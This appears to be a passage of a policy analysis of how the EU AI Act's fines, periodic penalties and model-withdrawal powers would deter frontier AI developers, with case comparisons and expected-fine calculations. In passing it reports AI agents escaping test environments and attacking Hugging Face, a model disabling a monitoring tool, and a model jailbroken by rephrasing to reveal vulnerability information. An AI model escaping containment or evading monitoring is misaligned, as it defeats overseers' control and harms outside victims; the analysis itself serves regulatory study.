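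*Promises Made, Then Broken, by Firms in S.E.C. Fraud Cases* (2011), a New York Times analysis by Edward Wyatt, found at least 51 cases in 15 years in which 19 American financial firms broke laws they had promised never to break again when settling earlier fraud cases. The S.E.C. rarely went back to court to enforce these promises. A behavioural order may therefore deter firms no better than a fine if the regulator doesn't enforce it.

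Not all companies reoffend. The US Department of Justice said in 2021 that 10% to 20% of its major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before, though some of the other companies may have reoffended without getting caught. Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), who worked at the department, reported in *Recidivism Eliminated* that no company convicted of taking part in a cartel in the United States since 1999 had been convicted of it again. They gave much of the credit to prison sentences for managers, which Article 101 does not provide for. But they were judging their own department's work, and researchers who count cartels worldwide have found many repeat offenders.

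Share prices help to separate the cost of a fine from the cost of ending the illegal conduct. *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* (Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta, 2013) covers some 250 companies in more than 100 EU competition cases. An investigation and its outcome lowered a company's value by roughly 3% to 4.5%, and the fine explained less than a tenth of that loss. Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta attributed most of the rest to the profits companies would lose by stopping the conduct.

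If investors are right about this, an order to stop costs a company far more than a fine, at least when the breach is a continuing source of profit, as a cartel is. But a developer that breaches the AI Act by skipping tests to launch a month early has already taken its profit by the time the Commission acts, and an order to test properly next time does not take that profit away. A fine is the better tool for that kind of breach, if it is large enough.

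Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, examined penalties that British financial regulators announced between 2001 and 2011. When a company had wronged its customers or investors, the reputational loss they calculated from share prices was nearly nine times the fine, but they found no such loss when it had harmed outsiders.

### Payments that grow every day

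A one-off fine gives a company no further reason to stop breaking the rules once it has paid, apart from the risk of another fine. Periodic penalty payments keep accruing until the company complies. EU competition law, the DSA and the DMA all allow them at up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company that resisted the original decision. In 2004 the European Commission fined it €497 million and ordered it to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. Microsoft paid the fine but did not supply adequate information. The Commission fined it another €280.5 million in 2006, at €1.5 million a day, and €899 million in 2008 for charging too much for the information. A court later reduced the 2008 fine to €860 million. Together, the two later fines were more than twice the original one.

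Microsoft cut its charges drastically in October 2007. The daily payments probably contributed to this, but Microsoft had also lost its main court case a month earlier, and with it any hope of overturning the order. The experience did not prevent every later breach. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show about 15 million Windows users a browser choice screen, as it had promised to do. Microsoft blamed a technical error.

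Periodic payments can also become a cost of doing business if they are too low. In 2021 the Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps in the Netherlands use other payment systems. The authority rejected the terms Apple offered, and Apple paid €5 million a week until it reached the €50 million limit. Each payment was less than 0.1% of Apple's weekly sales. Apple improved its terms in 2022, after the authority began preparing a new order with further penalties.

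The DMA cases of 2025 used a much higher rate. In April the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. The Commission gave both companies 60 days to comply before periodic payments could begin. At the maximum rate, Apple would have owed about $54 million a day and Meta about $23 million, so each company's payments would have matched its fine after ten or eleven days.

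Apple announced new terms on the day of the deadline. They let developers link to offers outside its app store but replaced the old charges with a complicated set of new ones. Apple also said it would appeal. Meta introduced an option with less personalised advertising in November 2024, before the fine but after the Commission had told it that the original choice appeared illegal. The Commission warned in June 2025 that Meta might still face daily payments. In December Meta agreed to offer users a clearer choice from January 2026.

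The timing suggests that the threat of further payments had more effect than the fines, which were tiny relative to turnover. The fines may still have mattered by showing that the Commission was willing to go further. The orders also specified what both companies had to change, which would have been much less clear from a fine alone.

#### The gap in Article 101

The AI Act may not let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments for general-purpose models. Article 101 mentions these payments but expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines. The implementing regulation also mentions such payments in its rules on time limits, but neither text sets a rate.

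A lawyer for the Commission could argue that these references would be pointless if the power did not exist. Recital 169, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, gives this argument a little support, since it calls for enforcement "inter alia, by means of fines", which implies other means. But those could just as well be orders to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

A developer's lawyer would answer that EU institutions have only the powers the law gives them, and that a penalty needs a clear legal basis. The DSA, by contrast, has a separate article that sets a maximum rate. In the X decision, the Commission used that article to threaten daily payments if X did not carry out its orders. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about its blue checkmarks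 and 90 to deal with its failings on advertising and research data. The developer's argument seems stronger, and the phrase in Article 101 looks like a remnant from another law or an earlier draft.

The Commission can partly make up for the gap. Failing to carry out a measure it has requested is a separate ground for a fine of up to 3% of annual turnover, so it could fine a developer once for the original breach and again for not complying. Daily payments at the usual maximum rate of 5% of daily turnover would take 219 days, or about seven months, to reach that amount, whatever the company's size. But a single fine would give the developer less reason to comply quickly, because the Commission would have to go through a new procedure to impose it, and a second month of disobedience would not automatically increase it.

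The penalties are different for products built on the models. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists both fines and periodic penalties among the AI Office's powers over AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same undertaking, also made the underlying model. Google's Gemini app would be an example. If the law firm's summary is right, Google could face daily payments for breaking the rules on the app but only a fine for neglecting the systemic risks of the underlying model.

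## How likely, how large and how late a fine would be

The hypothetical developer's expected fine of €90 million rests on a 30% chance of the maximum fine, payable at once, and is probably too high. A developer that breaks a rule pays nothing unless the AI Office finds out and can prove the breach, and even then the fine is likely to be below the ceiling and to come years later. A fuller calculation is

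expected fine = ceiling × chance of discovery × chance of proof × share of the ceiling imposed ÷ discount for delay

The Commission has not yet fined anyone for breaching the model rules, so nobody can measure how likely, how large or how late a fine would be. The percentages below are guesses, but the first cases and other EU laws give some idea of which guesses are reasonable.

### What the AI Office can find out

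The AI Office learns most of what it knows from the developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Constantin reports that one topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

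Written questions are not a very good way to detect a careless risk assessment, because the company chooses how to describe its own work. A false answer can itself lead to a fine, but only if the AI Office has another way to learn the truth.

It can also test the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. If a developer reports that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and the Commission's testers get such help within an hour, that would be strong evidence of a poor assessment. But an evaluation shows only what a model does now, so it may not reveal that a developer skipped its tests if the model happens to pass.

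Evaluations also need skilled people. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when enforcement began, according to The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. In late September the unit had about 40 people, according to a New York Times report cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the unit's staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The same article predicts that enforcement will depend mainly on complaints until then.

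The Commission can hire outside experts, including members of its scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any model provider in the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Access to models has been another obstacle, as with Anthropic's Mythos, but the Commission's new power to demand access should help.

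Whistleblowers could make up for some of these weaknesses, since a single engineer may know that a team left a bad result out of its report. The European Commission promises to keep what they report confidential. Anyone can use its separate complaint tool to report problems with AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot, but members of the public rarely know how a company tested a model. Many of the people who do know work in California, where the EU can do little to protect them from retaliation by their employers, although Californian law gives them some protection.

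We assume a 50% chance that a thin risk assessment would be discovered, which may well be too high. This reduces the expected fine from €300 million to €150 million.

### The incentive to disclose incidents

The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic both concern incidents that the companies disclosed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials say that OpenAI had told them earlier, so by "we" Benifei presumably meant Parliament. By either account, the AI Office did not discover the incident itself.

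Both companies then voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, received formal questions in response, and may now face proceedings. Another developer could conclude that it is safer not to volunteer information.

Suppose poor security at the hypothetical developer has led to a serious incident. If the company reports it, there is a 30% chance of a €100 million fine for the poor security. If it hides the incident and the Commission finds out, it pays €100 million for the poor security and another €100 million for failing to report. The two choices cost the same when the chance of exposure is 15%:

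30% × €100 million = 15% × €200 million

If the chance of being caught is below 15%, hiding is cheaper for a company than reporting. The Commission would lower that threshold to 10% if it cut fines by a third for companies that report promptly, and to 7.5% if it halved them.

An incident with an outside victim will usually become public. For example, Hugging Face's co-founder had already guessed from the sophistication of the attack that a leading AI lab was behind it. Exposure is much less likely if a model switches off a monitoring tool inside its developer's own network. Members of the scientific panel worry that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report on the two cases.

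Under EU competition law, the first member of a cartel to report it can escape the fine entirely. Neither Article 101 of the AI Act nor the implementing regulation contains a similar discount for disclosure, although the Commission could treat prompt reporting as a sign that a breach was less serious. One objection is that Article 55 already requires companies to report serious incidents, so a discount would reward them for obeying the law. Data protection authorities do not count compulsory reports under the GDPR in a company's favour for the same reason. Credit would make more sense for disclosures that go beyond the legal duty, such as reports of near misses.

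### Proving a breach

The Commission also has to show that the developer intentionally or negligently broke a specific duty. When the duty is as open-ended as reducing systemic risk, a developer can probably find respected researchers who consider its work adequate. EU courts usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical judgements, but they check its facts and reasoning.

In one respect, the Commission can more easily judge a developer that signed the code of practice, because the developer has written its own safety framework. If the framework promises certain safeguards before a model reaches a given level of ability, and the company releases the model without them, the Commission can judge the company against that promise. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

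We assume a 60% chance of proving the breach, which makes the expected fine €90 million, as in the earlier examples. But if the breach happened during internal testing, the chance may be zero, because the AI Act may not apply.

### Does the Act cover models under test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of an AI model from the Act until the model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to such activity. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Recital 97 supports this view, because under it a provider's duties apply once a model is on the market, and models used only for research, development and prototyping before then do not count as general-purpose AI models.

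The Commission does not claim that it can police ordinary tests, but an unnamed official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from its test environment and then affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker one for reading it into the existing Act, because Article 2(8) depends on when the testing takes place and contains no exception for tests that harm outsiders.

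The Act's exception for "testing in real world conditions" does not seem to cover an agent that escapes and attacks a real company. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape is an accident.

The Commission has better arguments if it does not rely on the escape alone. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would serve little purpose if everything that happens at that stage were exempt. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A defence lawyer would reply that Article 55 binds only the provider of a model already on the market, and that the Commission cannot use it to regulate tests of the next one.

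Whether the exemption for testing before a model goes on the market applies therefore depends partly on which models escaped. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models went on the EU market. But according to The Next Web, one of the two OpenAI models that escaped was Sol, the company's flagship, which developers were comparing with rival models that same month. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would be hard to apply to it, unless OpenAI could show that the tested version was a different model.

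A further argument concerns models that a company uses for its own work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines both sides and considers the question open, but finds that the exemptions hardly support excluding all internal use. The most persuasive argument for including it has three steps:

1. To be useful inside a company, a model usually needs tools and permissions, so the developer builds it into an AI system.
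2. When employees start using that system, the company has arguably put it into service.
3. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

On this reading, the duties begin when employees start using the model for real work, which may be months before its public release. A model used only for testing would still be exempt. A developer could also rely on the recital's exclusion of inessential internal processes, though that would be hard to argue if it uses the model to build its next product.

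Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's law on chemicals, which regulates small-scale research under controlled conditions more lightly than product development. Training a small model to study deception might qualify, but using a frontier model to improve the next commercial one probably would not. The analogy is imperfect, since some purely scientific projects are enormous and discoveries from basic research can end up in products.

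If the courts accept a broad exemption, developers will have a reason to call more of their work research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Its examples include Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. American courts were stricter with companies that claimed a research exemption from patent law while trying to earn money.

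The dispute affects some of the most capable models. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026. If the exemption is broad, the expected fine for handling such a model carelessly could be zero until its release.

### Why fines stay below the ceiling

A regulator that imposed the maximum fine for an ordinary breach could not fine a worse one more heavily. It also has to convince a court that the fine is proportionate, which is harder under a new law whose duties are still unclear.

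In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). The case concerned how Google ranked search results and how it stopped app developers from steering customers to offers elsewhere. The fine was about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 turnover, or about a fortieth of the 10% maximum the law allows. The Commission has been tougher in competition cases, and its 2018 Android fine reached nearly half of the 10% maximum.

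The hypothetical developer would be fined about €7.5 million or €138 million at these two shares of its ceiling. We assume a fine of a third of the ceiling, or €100 million, which reduces the expected fine from €90 million to €30 million.

The Commission wrote in its 2025 guidelines for model providers that it may treat commitments under the code of practice as a mitigating factor, but it did not promise a particular reduction. A 20% reduction, for example, would save the hypothetical developer €20 million if it were fined, or €6 million on average given a 30% chance of a fine. The €6 million would cover a good deal of paperwork but only about a day and a half of delay to a new model.

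### What delay does to a fine

The implementing regulation sets no deadline for a decision, and a developer can ask for more time to answer questions if it gives good reasons. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission must try to finish within 12 months, but the Google case took about 28 months from its opening in March 2024 to the fine. In the shopping case against Google, brought under ordinary competition law, the Commission opened proceedings in November 2010 and imposed the fine in June 2017, and the Court of Justice rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024.

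A fine costs less today if the company can invest the money until it has to pay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the maximum fine paid three years from now is worth

€300 million ÷ 1.10³ = €225 million

Because the fine would come late, the chance of the full fine has to exceed 59%, rather than 44%, to outweigh the €133 million gain from launching a month early. A start-up whose investors expect 25% a year would value the same fine at €154 million, so the chance would have to exceed 86%.

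Delaying a fine by appealing reduces its cost less than a slow investigation does. In EU competition cases, a company that appeals must either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. If it provides a guarantee and loses, it owes interest for the whole period. No interest builds up before the Commission's decision.

For a fast-growing developer, a rising ceiling on the fine can outweigh the discount for delay. If the Commission bases the ceiling on turnover in the year before its decision, and the hypothetical developer's turnover that year is €40 billion, the ceiling will be €1.2 billion, worth about €900 million today. A 15% chance of the full fine would then cancel the €133 million gain.

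Besides reducing the fine's present value, delay means that the executive who approved an early launch may have sold shares at a price the launch helped to raise and left the company before it pays the fine.

The table applies all four reductions to a thin risk assessment and compares it with a refusal to let the Commission test a model. The AI Office cannot miss a refusal, so we assume that discovery is certain, the chance of proof is 90% and the delay is only one year.

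| Step | Thin risk assessment | Refusal of access |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | €300 million | €300 million |
| After the chance of discovery | €150 million | €300 million |
| After the chance of proof | €90 million | €270 million |
| If the fine is a third of the ceiling | €30 million | €90 million |
| After discounting for delay | €23 million | €82 million |

The expected fine for the thin assessment is still many times the €1.4 million that The Future Society estimated for extra evaluations and documentation, but it equals only about five days of profit from the new model. If the Commission imposed a fortieth of the ceiling, as it did with Google in July, the expected fine would be about €1.7 million, only slightly more than the estimated cost of that work.

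### Pressure from Washington

The fine on Google also caused a trade dispute. President Donald Trump said the EU would pay a "very big price" (Gulf News, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*). Ingham reports that Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, a US trade law provision that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The US trade representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The threat was credible because Trump had just decided to impose duties of at least 10% on goods from around 60 countries (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*, 2026).

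The EU has far more at stake in such a dispute than a €300 million fine. It exported goods worth more than €500 billion to the United States in 2024. Raising tariffs on all of them by one percentage point would add over €5 billion a year in duties, although American buyers would bear part of that.

There is some evidence that US pressure has delayed EU decisions. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly postponed its online advertising fine on Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. It imposed the fine a few days later. The small Digital Markets Act fines on Apple and Meta that April might also reflect caution about trade, but the law had applied to both companies for little more than a year, which alone is a good reason for low fines. According to the New York Times report cited by Uuk, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided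 whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the possible geopolitical consequences.

The evidence that pressure has stopped fines altogether is much weaker. The Commission fined Google in July even though Trump had threatened tariffs over earlier decisions. *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026), a news report from the end of that month, put the past week's fines on large technology companies at billions of euros. The Commission also sent its first AI Act requests a month after Trump's threat, and in December it was preparing proceedings against two American developers.

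The US government may be less willing to defend OpenAI and Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. Washington would find it awkward to call a European investigation of the same incidents an attack on American business, though Trump has also called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax".

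Unlike a European developer such as Mistral, an American one can still hope that a trade dispute will delay or reduce its fine. If the hypothetical developer is American and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that political pressure will prevent a fine, its expected fine for the thin risk assessment falls from €23 million to €18 million, or about four days of profit from the new model.

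## Taking a model off the market

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand that a developer take a model off the EU market. That would cut off part of the profit from the model, possibly long before any fine.

### What the Commission can request

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures that the Commission may request from a provider where "necessary and appropriate":

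- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by completing missing documentation
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission has evaluated the model and the results raise serious and substantiated concern
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while recalling it also covers copies customers already have. The difference hardly matters for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once.

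The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. The Commission may therefore have to test a model itself and find a serious risk before it can have the developer redo a poor risk assessment. The last item has no such condition, although it is the most drastic. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a milder measure.

Before requesting any measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the law. The provider keeps selling its model, and the Commission gets a safeguard without years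 of litigation.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal means of halting AI, contrasts the word "request" in Article 93 with the stricter rule for AI systems. If the operator of a risky system does not correct it in time, the national authority "shall" act to ban, restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 93, the Commission may make a request, and if the developer refuses, the Act provides for a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

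So the power to withdraw a model depends on the power to fine, and the fine may be too small to make a developer comply. Suppose the hypothetical developer gets a fifth of its €40 billion annual sales from the EU and keeps 40% of that as profit, or about €267 million a month. If it refused a Commission request to withdraw all its models, five weeks of EU profit would cover the maximum fine of €300 million. If the request covered only the newest model, which earns €27 million a month in the EU, covering the fine would take eleven months of that model's earnings.

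A large developer would probably obey an order to withdraw a model anyway. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's prospectus. Those partners have large European businesses of their own and would be reluctant to keep offering a model the Commission wanted off the market. Many business customers would also follow their lawyers' advice to stop using it.

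### Urgent orders

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, gives the European Commission a faster power, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The finding of a breach need only be prima facie, meaning that a breach looks likely on a first examination, but the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

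The regulation sets no maximum length for such an order. It also has no special procedure for hearing the developer first, although general EU law gives companies a right to be heard.

A developer could challenge the power itself. The Commission wrote the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. A developer could argue that stopping sales is far more than a procedural detail, and that only the EU's legislators could have granted such a power, as they did in the Digital Services Act's article on interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, so the regulation only lets it act sooner. The developer's argument is serious, and no court has ruled on it.

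It is also unclear what happens if a developer ignores an interim order. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, but an interim order under the implementing regulation may not count as such a measure. The Commission could reduce this risk by sending an Article 93 request at the same time.

An urgent order also requires a likely breach, so it doesn't cover a dangerous model whose developer seems to have followed every rule. For a model still in testing, the dispute over when the Act's duties begin would come up again.

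Even so, the threat of an interim order can work quickly. On 22 April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to use the Digital Services Act to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. It feared that the scheme was addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the scheme in the EU two days later, and that August the Commission legally bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw it permanently. The scheme was new and had started in only two EU countries, so TikTok gave up much less than a developer would by withdrawing its main model.

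### The route through chatbots and other products

The AI Office has firmer powers over AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Digital Omnibus made it the only supervisor of these systems, with exceptions such as those for certain regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Under the new articles set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can withdraw or recall these systems after notifying the national authorities concerned. If a company disobeys the Office's orders, the Office can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The National Law Review likens the new powers to those of EU competition regulators.

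The daily payments could still be too low. Based on last year's turnover of €10 billion, the hypothetical developer would owe at most €1.4 million a day, while its EU profit is about €8.8 million a day. Even with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be only €5.5 million a day. The Office also has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which include requiring internet companies to restrict access to a website when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works.

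The main weakness of this route is that it works only if the product breaks a rule for products. A careless assessment of a model's systemic risks breaks a rule for models, so it does not by itself allow the AI Office to withdraw the chatbot. Most duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply until December 2027 or later, and a general chatbot may not count as high-risk. Some bans already apply. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, the Office has been able to act against a chatbot that foreseeably produces intimate images of real people without their consent, if its maker has not taken reasonable precautions.

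The route also does not cover products that other companies build on the model, most of which national authorities supervise. Subscriptions brought in only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra. The rest came from usage charges, including those paid by companies that build Claude into their own products. If the AI Office withdrew the Claude app, many of those customers could continue as before.

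### What losing the EU market would cost

Eastmoney reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. That includes Britain, Japan, India and many other countries, so the EU's share must be lower. The table compares lost sales, at the third quarter's pace, with the maximum fine based on 2025 turnover ($138 million) and on estimated 2026 turnover ($1.5 billion). It shows lost sales for two assumed EU shares and for the full third, which is the upper limit.

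| EU share of Anthropic's sales | Sales lost per month | Time until lost sales reach $138 million | Time until they reach $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 billion | 7 days | 81 days |
| 20% | $1.1 billion | 4 days | 41 days |
| 33% | $1.9 billion | 2 days | 24 days |

A complete withdrawal would therefore cost Anthropic more in lost sales within about a week than the largest fine it could receive in December 2026. This is largely because Anthropic is growing rapidly, and a withdrawal would stop current sales while the fine is based on past ones. A company with steady turnover and a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose as much in sales as the maximum fine after 55 days.

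Lost sales overstate the damage, because a company that serves fewer customers needs less computing power. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin in the third quarter mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If Anthropic lost its EU customers, it could rent less short-term computing or use it to serve customers elsewhere. But it had $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due in the year from 30 September, and most of these would presumably remain.

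The Commission would also be more likely to target one model than a whole company. The hypothetical developer would lose only €27 million of profit a month if customers returned to its older models, but the loss could approach €267 million if they moved all their work to a rival. Switching is fairly easy, since many companies already buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out.

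For a large group such as Alphabet, however, a fine would probably do much more harm than withdrawing a model. Alphabet got 29% of its 2024 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but it could still sell search advertising there after withdrawing a Gemini model. A fine based on the whole group's turnover could be as much as $12.1 billion. Withdrawal would be worst for a European developer such as Mistral, which depends more on its home market. A start-up with no EU customers would lose nothing at first.

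### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

No public case shows how a developer responds when the Commission demands a withdrawal, but national authorities have blocked chatbots under data protection law. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages.

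OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age. In December 2024, nearly 21 months after the order, the authority fined the company €15 million. OpenAI contested the fine.

OpenAI changed its product within a month of the order, but lost Italian sales can hardly have been the reason. OpenAI said that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue below €1 million. The company probably cared more that other countries might follow Italy, since several European authorities were already asking questions. The changes were also cheap. A developer might resist for longer if it had to retrain a model or give up its most profitable features.

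DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, responded differently when the Italian authority asked in January 2025 how it handled personal data. Its companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people could reportedly still reach the website. They could also download and run DeepSeek's open-weight models without sending any data to the company.

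A market ban puts the least pressure on developers that do not need the market. OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Europe, so it had something to lose by refusing to comply. DeepSeek made little or no money in Italy and had no office there, so the authority had to rely largely on app stores and other intermediaries to enforce the ban.

### The American export controls of June 2026

Anthropic faced a much larger disruption in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was taking both models offline. The media reported that Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House.

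The restriction covered only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus, says the company did so to be certain of complying. Anthropic presumably could not check every user's nationality at short notice. An EU withdrawal would be easier to confine to Europe, since a company can estimate users' locations much more easily than it can establish their citizenship.

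Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the restrictions. The government later lifted them, and the company made the models available again.

The shutdown did not stop Anthropic's growth. Sacra gives its revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, when the shutdown began. Sales grew by almost half in the third quarter, and the company's valuation in November was well above its May level. We cannot tell how much more it would have sold without the restrictions. Anthropic lost only two models and could still sell older ones, and the government relented. A year-long EU withdrawal could do more damage, even though it would affect fewer customers.

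The case shows how quickly a developer can act when it takes an order seriously. But a person who deliberately breaks American export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, and Anthropic's leaders live in the United States. Article 101 of the AI Act provides only for fines on the company.

An order against one developer may also make others more careful. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now think twice before releasing its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. He regarded this as a "chilling effect" on research. A regulator that wants developers to test models thoroughly before release would welcome some of that caution, provided developers know how to avoid an order.

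That was a problem in June, when Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter arguing that any model built to write secure code can find vulnerabilities. If a developer cannot see why a regulator withdrew one model and not another, it may delay releases or spend more on lobbying without making its models safer.

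### Would the Commission really do it?

Withdrawing a model would hurt Europeans as well as its developer, so the developer may doubt that the Commission would order it. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), studied Italy's ChatGPT block using hourly output on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, from more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block and use of Tor, a tool that hides a user's location, both rose, so part of the recovery probably came from people who evaded the block.

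A withdrawal today might be more disruptive, because businesses now use AI agents for long tasks inside their own systems. It could also reduce security. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, pointed out in June that companies use the restricted Anthropic models to find flaws in their own code, so taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers.

Withdrawing a single company's model is easier because many customers could switch to another supplier. Withdrawing the best models of both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the Commission is questioning, would be much harder. Linthicum said that Europe had no real alternative of its own to the American models. The Commission would also have to consider American retaliation, which a withdrawal seems at least as likely to provoke as a fine.

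EU courts require measures to be proportionate, so they would ask whether something milder would have worked. For example, the Commission could restrict a model to vetted customers or have the developer disable the tools that make an attack possible. Such restrictions are more believable threats than a complete ban because they do less harm to ordinary users, and they also cost the developer less.

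A developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure and to suspend it while the case continues. For a suspension, it must show that it has a plausible case and that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. The court doesn't normally treat financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. In December 2004, Microsoft failed to get a suspension of the order to share technical information with its rivals. A frontier developer with billions in cash would struggle to show that withdrawing one model from the EU might ruin it, although it could argue that it would never win back its share of a fast-moving market.

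The Commission has seldom used its urgent powers in competition law. In October 2019 it ordered the chip maker Broadcom to stop applying certain contract terms while its investigation continued. The order was the Commission's first of this kind in 18 years, and it came nearly four months after the case opened. Officials might act faster in an AI emergency, but a developer could reasonably expect them to hesitate.

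#### Threats to leave

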